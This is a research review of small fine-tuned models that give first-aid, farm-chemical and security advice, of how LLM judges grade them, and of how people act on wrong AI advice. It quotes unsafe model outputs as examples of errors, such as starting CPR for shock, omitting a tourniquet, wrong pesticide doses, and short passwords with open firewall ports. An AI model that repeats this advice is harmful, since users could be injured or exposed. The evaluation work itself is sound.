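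The reply about the bleeding forearm, which left out the tourniquet, also wrongly told the user to begin CPR if the person showed signs of shock. CPR is for someone who is not breathing normally. When asked about a conscious adult who was choking, the model again said to begin CPR immediately and left out the back blows and chest thrusts that might have cleared the airway.

The fine-tuned model may have had fewer flagged answers partly because its replies were much shorter, which left less room for a dangerous instruction. The base model with retrieval wrote the longest replies, at 162 words, and had the most flags, at 19.

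Retrieval raised the score by 0.17 points, which could be due to chance. The software searched only the training examples, so it gave the model no new information. Retrieval raised the score by at least 1.25 points on four questions and lowered it by at least 0.75 on four others. Storing the weights at 8 bits instead of 4 made almost no difference, and neither did asking for a longer answer. In another version, the model checked its own replies and replaced any it judged unsafe with a fixed message about keeping the person still and watching their breathing. At least one judge still flagged nine answers.

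The medical professional later scored 40 answers, from four versions of the model answering the same ten questions, without knowing which version had written each one. The base model averaged 1.30, the fine-tuned model 2.30 and the fine-tuned model with retrieval 2.40. The judges' averages for the same answers were slightly lower, at 1.03, 2.15 and 2.23. This supports the judges' use of the marking scheme, but it does not independently test the scheme. The reviewer had already approved the reference answers and worked from them, so a second doctor might have disagreed with both the reviewer and the judges.

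Salvi and colleagues conclude that the model is not ready for emergency use. A multiple-choice test might have given a very different impression. In *Pocket RAG*, an even smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, used retrieval to answer 94.5% of 200 multiple-choice first-aid questions correctly, without any first-aid training.

### What the first-aid training answers contained

The training answers are one likely cause of the low scores. Muna, Salvi and colleagues (2025) built *FirstAidQA* by having ChatGPT-4o-mini write question-answer pairs from a 2019 first-aid book. Three medical professionals reviewed 200 of the pairs and rated them 4.7 out of 5 for relevance and 4.2 for clarity, but only 3.7 for safety and accuracy.

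The researchers list eight of the reviewed answers as potentially unsafe or inaccurate. If the sample is typical, the full set contains more than 200 such answers. One answer recommends vinegar for a stingray wound, which needs hot water instead. Another suggests sweeping a finger through a choking person's mouth, which can push the object deeper. Not every flag is convincing. The reviewers flagged an answer that said to remove a tick with fine-tipped tweezers, but recommended the same method in their comment on another answer.

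Omissions in the training data may have mattered more than errors. Salvi and colleagues searched the 4,441 training answers for details that their marking scheme requires. Only five answers mentioned a tourniquet, and none said how far above the wound to place it. Only three gave the standard CPR ratio of 30 compressions to two breaths. The model could have learned little about either from these examples.

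The two papers also differ on which treatment for choking is safe. ANZCOR recommends back blows followed by chest thrusts, so the HandsOnAid marking scheme treats abdominal thrusts as dangerous. But the FirstAidQA reviewers recommended back blows followed by abdominal thrusts, and 41 training answers mention abdominal thrusts. A reply that satisfied those reviewers could therefore score no more than 1 in the HandsOnAid test. Developers need to choose a guideline before they write the training examples, because otherwise they may train a model to give answers that lose marks in their own test.

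### Bengali farm advice with chemicals and doses

In farming, the wrong chemical or dose can ruin a crop or injure the person spraying. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026), a protocol for a Qwen3-8B farm adviser, lists pesticide dosage among the questions that must not be left to a model alone. In *KrishokChat*, Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) tested how well models handle such questions in Bengali.

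To avoid model-written facts, they copied the answers from 284 official publications and varied only the questions, for example by putting them into six Bengali dialects. They then used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-4-E4B, a small open-weight Google model, for 2,680 steps of 16 examples each, or about 43,000 examples. Many of these examples ask for the same information in different words. For instance, the 22,586 general-knowledge training questions come from only 3,203 underlying items.

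The researchers compared the resulting model, KrishokChat-4B, with five other models on 346 questions about treating crops. An answer counted as correct only if its chemical, dose and unit matched the source. It counted as a hallucination if it gave a treatment that the source did not support. For example, when asked what to spray on rice with blast disease, a model recommended carbendazim at 5 grams per litre, but the source recommended mancozeb at 2 grams per litre.

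The models answered each question under two conditions. In the "closed-book" condition, they were given only the question. In the "oracle" condition, they were also given the passage that contained the answer, as if a retrieval system had worked perfectly. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Correct, closed-book | Correct, oracle | Hallucinated, closed-book | Hallucinated, oracle |
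|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 44 | 52 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 39 | 54 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33 | 50 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13 | 41 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 31 | 2 | 5 |
| KrishokChat-4B (fine-tuned) | 36 | 35 | 9 | 6 |

Every model hallucinated in 4% to 7% of its answers even when given the right passage, so perfect retrieval would not have eliminated hallucinations. Qwen and Llama had lower rates without the passage because they often named no treatment, which shows that a low hallucination rate can simply mean that a model's answers contain little information.

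The passage made every untuned model more accurate but did not help KrishokChat-4B. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to answer from memory and rely less on the passage, although the researchers did not test this. A developer who plans to combine fine-tuning with retrieval should check that the model still uses the retrieved text.

The scoring would count a treatment as a hallucination even if it appeared in a different official manual, and would not accept a correct dose given in a different unit. In the oracle condition, about 59% of KrishokChat-4B's answers were neither correct nor hallucinated. The researchers call these omissions, but some probably named the right chemical in the wrong format.

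A second pass through the training data cut the share of correct closed-book answers from 36% to zero, although the model named the right chemicals about as often as before. The hallucination rate rose from 9% to 13%. With the passage supplied, however, the same version got 42% right, better than after one pass. Reza and colleagues could not explain the drop in closed-book accuracy and released the model from the first pass.

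The models also received 323 questions that a careful adviser would not answer directly. The right response was to refuse 51 of them and to ask for a missing detail in the other 272. For example, if a farmer writes only that the leaves are turning yellow, the model should ask which crop it is. KrishokChat-4B responded correctly to one of the 323 questions, GPT-OSS-120B to 24%, Gemma 4 26B to 19% and Llama 3.1 8B to 3%.

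Reza and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned always to answer because every training example supplied an answer. This fits the training formula, but they did not test it by varying the share of refusals in the training data. They also did not test Gemma-4-E4B before fine-tuning, so the size of the loss is unknown. Llama, at 3%, was almost as bad without any farm training.

The researchers also collected 1,000 real farmers' questions from interviews, Facebook groups and a farming website, and tested the models on 350 of them. A program found numbers that the reference passage didn't support in 41% of KrishokChat-4B's answers, compared with 20% on the general questions the researchers had constructed. A single researcher had chosen the reference passage in most cases, so some of these numbers may have been right, but testing only on constructed questions would still have underestimated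 the problem.

Reza and colleagues rule out using KrishokChat-4B as an adviser because it invents treatments about as often as the untuned models and almost never refuses. They say any system built on their data needs human oversight if it gives advice on chemicals or doses.

### Expert-checked facts for farmers in Bihar

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Digital Green, the organisation behind the Farmer.Chat advice service, prepared its training data. Four experts corrected model-written answers to farmers' questions and added local details for the Indian state of Bihar. Two reviewers independently scored a fifth of the answers and agreed on more than 90% of quantities such as doses. Digital Green then used language-model prompts to split the 11,966 approved answers into 110,723 "golden facts", each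 a single instruction, such as how much urea to apply and how many days after transplanting.

The system's fine-tuned model lists the relevant facts, and a second model, instructed to add nothing, turns the list into a friendly reply to the farmer. Developers can inspect the facts before the second model rewrites them. Gemma 3n E4B, a small open-weight model, was the best of three at the rewriting. It raised the safety rating given by GPT-4o from 3.44 to 4.10 out of 5. That rating rewards precautions and referrals to local experts, so a reply that gives the wrong dose but good advice about gloves could still score well.

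To measure the fine-tuned model's facts, the researchers compared them with the golden facts on 1,197 held-out questions. Recall (R) is the share of golden facts that the model produced. Precision (P) is the share of the model's facts that matched a golden one. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The table shows the results in percent, after training on 9,572 questions.

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after | F1 before | F1 after |
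|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2 | 50.3 | 64.3 | 53.3 | 37.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4 | 15.1 | 94.2 | 84.3 | 23.5 | 25.6 |

The large improvement came from GPT-4o Mini, whose weights are not public. Llama 3 8B, the only open-weight model the researchers fine-tuned, hardly improved and still missed about 85% of the golden facts. Gemma 2 9B, another open-weight model, reached an F1 of 39.1% without fine-tuning, so the choice of base model mattered far more than fine-tuning.

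Singh and colleagues suggest that Llama may have been too small. Another possible reason is that they applied LoRA only to its attention layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model trained this way learned only 1% of new facts. HandsOnAid applied LoRA to the feed-forward layers as well.

Both models became less precise. Singh and colleagues accept this because they consider a missing dose or precaution more dangerous than a slightly inaccurate extra fact. That is reasonable for an irrelevant tip but not for an invented dose, and precision does not distinguish between them. The researchers therefore also checked answers to 200 pesticide questions for direct contradictions of the golden facts. The rate was 3.2% for untuned models and 1.4% for the complete system, or about six contradictions against three, which is too few to show that the system was safer.

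Agronomists who compared answers from GPT-4o Mini before and after fine-tuning preferred the fine-tuned version in 203 of 308 cases. They could not rate the two answers as equal, which may have exaggerated the preference, and only one agronomist judged each pair.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini scored 14.5 points higher on F1 than GPT-4, an older and larger model, and cost 85% less to run. The saving came from using a smaller model, since GPT-4o Mini cost the same to run before fine-tuning. It also matched GPT-4's F1 before fine-tuning, so the gain in F1 came from fine-tuning. The cost comparison excludes the experts' time, which may be the larger expense for a small organisation.

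Adding machine-generated examples did not reliably replace expert checking. Fine-tuned on expert-checked data alone, GPT-4o Mini had an F1 of 51.8%. The researchers then mixed in examples that language models had produced from documents, videos and web pages. With 62,000 mixed examples, F1 fell to 33.0%, lower than before any fine-tuning. With 130,000, it was 52.7%.

### Comparing the three studies

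| Study and base model | Training examples | Main grader | Change after fine-tuning | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues: Gemma 2B | 4,441, written by a language model | Four LLM judges | Mean score from 1.26 to 2.34 out of 5 | 9 of 41 answers flagged as unsafe |
| Reza and colleagues: Gemma-4-E4B | About 43,000, with answers from official publications | Software that matches chemicals and doses | Unknown, because the base model was not tested | 6% hallucinated treatments with the right passage, 9% without |
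| Singh and colleagues: Llama 3 8B | 9,572, checked by experts | Language-model prompt that matches facts | F1 from 23.5% to 25.6% | 85% of golden facts missing |
| Singh and colleagues: GPT-4o Mini (closed) | 9,572, checked by experts | Language-model prompt that matches facts | F1 from 37.2% to 51.8% | 50% of golden facts missing |

The scores use different scales, so they can't be used to rank the models. Only HandsOnAid, with 41 questions, provides direct evidence that fine-tuning greatly improved a small open-weight model's advice.

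All three studies suggest that missing information is at least as serious as false information. HandsOnAid left out the tourniquet, Llama 3 8B left out most of the golden facts, and most of KrishokChat-4B's treatment answers counted as omissions.

The studies can't separate the effect of who wrote the training answers from the effects of the model, the subject and the test. KrishokChat-4B invented treatments even though it was trained on official text, and expert checking of the training answers did little to improve Llama 3 8B. These results don't show that model-written answers are just as good. To find out, researchers would have to train separate copies of the same model on each kind of answer and give them the same test.

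None of the researchers measured calibration. KrishokChat-4B's failure to refuse or ask for details is the closest they come to showing that a fine-tuned adviser answers too readily.

### How far to trust LLM judges

Language models did much of the grading in these studies because they are fast and cheap. Each HandsOnAid judge made 664 assessments, far more than a busy doctor could make. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons between chatbot answers. It also lists known biases of model judges, which can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, or their own answers.

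Judges are better at detecting large differences than small ones. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), their average scores were close to those of agronomists, but the correlation between individual scores was only low to medium. HandsOnAid's 1.08-point gain from fine-tuning is therefore believable, but its 0.17-point gain from retrieval is too small to rely on.

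A judge also needs something to check an answer against. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in records of a medical AI agent's work and gave the records to six open-weight judges. When the judges saw only the final answer, they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct records. They did much better when they could see the patient data. MedGemma, a model specialised in medicine, was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses, so training in a field does not guarantee a better judge. Salvi and colleagues gave their judges a reference answer for every question, which probably helped.

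Many LLM judges are too lenient. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed part of the user's last message from medical conversations and tested whether models noticed the gap. Two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70% of a sample of 50 replies, while the four LLM judges approved between 66% and 84%. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), a judge rated 61 of 88 conversations "Strong", and human review reduced the number to 42. The HandsOnAid judges were slightly stricter than the medical professional, perhaps because the safety rules left them less discretion.

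The KrishokChat results show that general ratings can miss unsupported numbers. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, gave Gemini-2.5-FL's closed-book answers to general farming questions an average of 4.96 out of 5 for helpfulness, but a program found unsupported numbers in 37% of them. Reza and colleagues had not compared the judge with human graders, and they treat its scores only as a rough guide. *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a paper on a Ghanaian farm adviser, includes such a comparison, using 135 reports that agricultural officers had verified.

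A judge may also favour models from its own company. When GPT-5.5 graded its own replies in Afrasyab's test, it rated 14% of them overconfident, while judges from three other companies rated 30% overconfident. Such bias probably does not explain HandsOnAid's improvement. An OpenAI model wrote the training answers, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol measured the smallest gain of the four judges.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

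n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. With the same correlation, a fourth judge would raise that only to 1.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth 2.2, and all nine were wrong on 5% of the items.

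Two of the judges that Hossain and colleagues tested also graded HandsOnAid. The correlation could differ for first-aid answers, but four matching verdicts on a HandsOnAid answer are probably much weaker evidence than the same verdict from four doctors working separately. In Afrasyab's test, the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four judges had approved.

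## Experiments on how people use wrong advice

A wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it, and tests that grade a model's answers don't measure how often that happens. Researchers who study automation bias usually record what a person would decide alone, show the person wrong advice, and count how often a right decision turns into a wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues note in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) that the figure was 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies of computer advice. This count misses other failures, such as when a user leaves out a vital fact or ignores a right answer.

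### A security adviser that gave bad advice

Few experiments have had people use a fine-tuned open-weight model. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 15 participants, none of them a security professional. Each played a new employee who had to set up a work laptop with help from the company's chatbot, and had no internet access to check its advice. The chatbot ran on two fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. Unknown to the participants, one version gave sound advice on the first three tasks and the other gave bad advice on the last two. The order of the five tasks varied between participants, so each task came with bad advice for some of them.

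| Task | Bad advice | Trusted the chatbot | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Run more than one program at once | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall | Open two ports that should stay closed | 3 | 3 |
| Password | Use only three or four characters | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Switch it off or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |

Eight participants followed all the bad advice they received and four followed some of it. These counts imply that participants followed bad advice in at least 20 of 30 tasks, but the paper also gives a total of 16, so the compliance rate was between about half and two-thirds.

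Many people followed advice they didn't believe. Participants distrusted the chatbot in 17 of 28 ratings when its advice was bad, and four of them gave it very low ratings but completed the task anyway. One had never configured a firewall and followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". These participants had no other source to turn to, so they had no better option even when they doubted the advice.

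Familiarity with the topic was the best predictor of whether participants distrusted the advice. They could see the risk of leaving a laptop unlocked without technical knowledge, but running two antivirus programs sounded like sensible extra protection, and the participants who objected already knew that it was not. Passwords were a partial exception, because some participants accepted the chatbot's argument for short ones, which was that long ones were out of date.

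Participants also tended to trust the chatbot more when it correctly described where to find a setting, even if its advice about the setting was wrong. A model that gives cargo advice could gain unearned trust in the same way, by naming the right form but giving the wrong stowage category.

The study had only 15 participants and about six ratings per topic, so it can't give precise rates. The bad advice always came last, after participants had had a chance to find the chatbot useful. The task instructions also told participants to act on the chatbot's advice, which probably made them more likely to follow it. However, an employer who installs a chatbot on a ship to give advice may create the same expectation.

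### How length and explanations affect trust

People who can't judge an answer by its content have to rely on its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell from the wording whether an answer is right. In their experiments, 301 people in the US read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The questions were trivia or came from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

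When the models explained their answers in their usual style, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the explanations.

The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. The average AUROC across the models was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. Fine-tuning can change the length of a model's answers. It made HandsOnAid's answers much shorter, so its errors might look less convincing, but Salvi and colleagues did not test the model with users.

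An explanation can also mislead people just by being there. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw an answer from a fictional model, sometimes with an explanation, links to sources or both. The table shows the percentage of participants' final answers that were right.

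| Shown with the model's answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so some of that difference may come from the questions. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the figures in the last column are lower than they would be on familiar subjects.

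### Facts that users leave out

A model that would give the right advice from a full description of a problem can give the wrong advice when the user leaves details out. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, chose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. One group used the language model GPT-4o, another used the open-weight Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search.

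Given the full text of each scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. These participants chose the right action no more often than the control group, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

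The transcripts show that Llama 3 named a relevant condition in only 67.0% of its conversations with participants, compared with 99.2% of cases when it had the full scenario. Many participants then left the right condition out of their final answers. Across the three models, about 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those participants listed, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

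Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

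A frightened user giving first aid might type only that an arm is bleeding, without saying that they have already tried pressing on the wound. Advice to apply pressure would then be the wrong treatment, even though it is a reasonable reply to the message. A good adviser would ask what the user had already tried, but a fine-tuned model may not. KrishokChat-4B almost never asked for missing details in its farming test.

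Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024. Newer models may be better at asking questions, but high scores on a written test will not show whether they are. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it chose the right action in 57.3% of cases, much more often than the real participants did, and its results only weakly predicted the participants' results.

### Professionals who follow wrong advice

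Training and experience reduce the risk but don't remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

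The group whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the difference on those cases was probably larger. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because both groups had access to advice, the trial shows how much worse wrong advice is than right advice, but not whether the physicians would have done better without any.

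In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer with citations. The model was Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, with retrieval from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 mistakes but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

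In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these (35%). Those 17 are only 2% of all 736 decisions, so a low overall rate of automation bias can simply mean that the model was seldom wrong when the physician was right.

Physicians kept their own right answer much less often when they thought at least one cited source supported the model's wrong answer (8 of 23 cases) than when they thought none did (23 of 25). The numbers are small. The researchers also did not assign the citations at random, so physicians may have been least sure of themselves in the cases where a source seemed to support the error.

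This result seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that sources made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, but the sources in their experiment were mostly accurate and often contradicted the wrong answer. A source protects users only if it shows them the error. A ship's officer could be more confident in a misread rule if a genuine page reference appears beside it.

An earlier experiment with X-ray images suggests how strong the effect can be after a run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong.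 For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. An officer who gets good answers about common cargoes could come to trust the advice in the same way, and then carry that trust over to a question about a rare one.

These results make it possible to refine the earlier comparison between a bystander and a trained first-aider. Let h be the chance that the person is right alone and p the chance that the model is right. Let a be the share of right advice that the person adopts after starting with a wrong answer, and k the share of wrong advice that the person resists after starting with a right one. If the person's errors and the model's are independent, and the person keeps any answer that the model agrees with, accuracy with advice is

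h + (1 − h) × p × a − h × (1 − p) × (1 − k)

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study corrected 64% of their wrong answers after right advice (a = 0.64) and kept 65% of their right answers after wrong advice (k = 0.65). At those rates, with a model that is right 70% of the time, a bystander who would be right 40% of the time alone would improve to about 63%, while a first-aider who would be right 90% of the time alone would drop to about 85%. To break even, the first-aider would have to keep a right answer about five out of six times when the model's advice is wrong. People and models tend to get the same hard questions wrong, which would shrink both the bystander's gain and the first-aider's loss.

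### Good advice that people ignore

People also reject correct advice, so making them more suspicious is not a complete solution. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had access missed most of its potential benefit to their diagnoses.

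About three-quarters of studies on distrust of algorithms find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer in only 64% of cases, and in 34% when they saw no supporting citation.

Some safeguards against automation bias make this problem worse. One is to require people to make a decision before they see the advice. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues explain in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) that this can make people less likely to accept advice, whether or not it is correct. That may be worthwhile for a first-aider whose own decisions are usually right, but a bystander who is usually wrong would lose most of the benefit of the advice.

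### Whether expressions of doubt improve decisions

A better safeguard would make people doubt only the wrong answers, but models seldom indicate which answers those are. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt, so an officer who looked up only the hedged answers would miss those errors. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers.

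Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of wording that matches the model's confidence. They showed participants explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and participants lowered or raised their estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers then analysed only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, participants gave better calibrated estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

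However, participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They recognised that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Doubt is more useful to an officer who can look up the entry in the IMDG Code. A bystander with no manual and no signal may be in the same position as these participants.

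Hedging may also lead people to reject correct advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) covers dialogues in which an AI partner sometimes misunderstood what a person was referring to. When the AI hedged wrong messages, people's acceptance of them fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When it hedged correct messages, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. The researchers treat the second comparison as descriptive, but it suggests that an adviser that hedges at the wrong moments could do more harm than good.

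### Time pressure and physical danger

There appears to be no published trial in which people in physical danger, or a ship's crew, received wrong advice from a language model. Bean and colleagues' participants read about their symptoms on a screen, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test urgency or stress. Two experiments put medical professionals under time pressure, but neither used a language model.

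In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. Half the images had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a correct assessment after seeing a wrong estimate from the system. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts gave more weight to the system's estimate. More experienced experts relied on the system less.

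Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 emergency, surgical and critical care clinicians on simulated cases of injured children. The clinicians had to decide quickly whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The researchers controlled the AI recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong. The clinicians made better decisions with the recommendations and supporting information than without AI help.

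Wrong recommendations persuaded few of the clinicians. In 71 decisions, the clinician was still working on the case when a wrong recommendation appeared, and they switched to a wrong answer in only two. Failing to follow correct recommendations was more common. Clinicians who had already chosen a wrong answer kept it in 51 decisions despite a correct recommendation and switched to the right answer in 15. Twelve of the 35 clinicians said they had ignored the recommendations altogether.

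Timing probably explains much of this resistance. The recommendations appeared only at the end of each case, after most clinicians had decided. Earlier experiments with non-experts, reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues, suggest that people short of time tend to keep whichever decision comes first, their own or the machine's. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medical services, adds that people rely more on AI when they have had little time to observe the situation. A bystander who opens a first-aid app before forming a plan gets the advice first, and so may be less resistant to it than the clinicians were.

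The closest evidence from shipping concerns equipment rather than advice in words. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a simulator study in which 82.5% of cadets and 66.6% of experienced navigators said they trusted the automation only slightly, but many of them kept relying on compromised equipment. Like the laptop users who followed a chatbot they distrusted, they acted with more trust than they reported. This is a reason for caution about surveys such as *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), which asked bridge officers about AI advice on avoiding collisions but did not measure how they respond when the advice is wrong.

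Laboratory studies may also exaggerate automation bias. Nine of the experiments collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result, and the effect was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which physicians' notes showed no sign of being copied from the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, so the trial does not show whether the physicians would have caught it.

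How these results carry over depends heavily on whether the user can check the advice. According to earlier research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out alone. An officer in port has time to make such a check by looking up a stowage category in the Code. A farm worker with an unlabelled sprayer or a bystander beside a bleeding patient usually has no comparable way to check, so they are more like the laptop users, most of whom followed at least some of the bad advice.

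## Reports from workplaces and field deployments

Experiments show that people often follow wrong advice, but they can't show how often this happens at work or whether anyone gets hurt. Workplace reports come closer to showing this, but most concern general chatbots or don't identify the model, so they apply to fine-tuned open-weight advisers only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable for the kinds of error a model makes, such as repeating an outdated rule, but not for how often it makes them.

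Some of the evidence covers AI of every kind. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) set out to document how companies overseen by Britain's Health and Safety Executive use AI in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*. According to HSE Review's *UK examines AI in workplace safety* (2025), a report from the Executive drew on about 250 cases, many of them systems that inspect, control or monitor equipment rather than give advice. Respondents named over-reliance and loss of skill among the risks, but these were concerns, not recorded accidents.

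### Errors in AI-written safety documents

*Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) describes a survey of 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. TRADESAFE, a US company that sells workplace safety equipment, ran the survey in September 2026 and published the results on 6 October. One in five workers said they had witnessed an adverse outcome linked to an error in an AI-generated safety document.

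Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) breaks this figure down. Near misses were the most common outcome (11%), followed by minor injuries (7%), failed inspections (6%), damage to equipment or property (5%) and serious injuries (3%). These add up to more than 20%, so some workers must have reported more than one kind. If the percentages refer to all 514 respondents, about 15 people had seen a serious injury, though several could have seen the same one.

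The wording leaves workers to judge whether an error caused the outcome. Human Resources Director describes the outcomes as "linked to" an error, and EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) describes them as "associated with" one. A worker may know that a procedure left out a step and that a colleague was hurt, but not whether the colleague had read the procedure. The results also cover generative AI in general and don't separate chatbots from fine-tuned models.

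In the same survey, 36% of workers said they had seen an AI-generated safety document with a fault such as an outdated requirement, a vague instruction or a missing hazard step. That figure is surprisingly high, because only 399 respondents could see how their employer produced its safety documents, and 51% of those, or about 203 people, said it used generative AI. If the 36% refers to all 514 respondents, about 185 people reported seeing a faulty AI document, nearly as many as said their employer used AI. Such faults may be very common, but some workers may also have assumed that a poor document came from a chatbot.

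Among company leaders, 74% said that the documents were independently reviewed before use, compared with 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. TRADESAFE's vice president, Herbert Post, suggests that leaders may believe a check takes place that workers never see. The respondents could also work for companies with different practices, so the gap does not prove that the leaders were mistaken.

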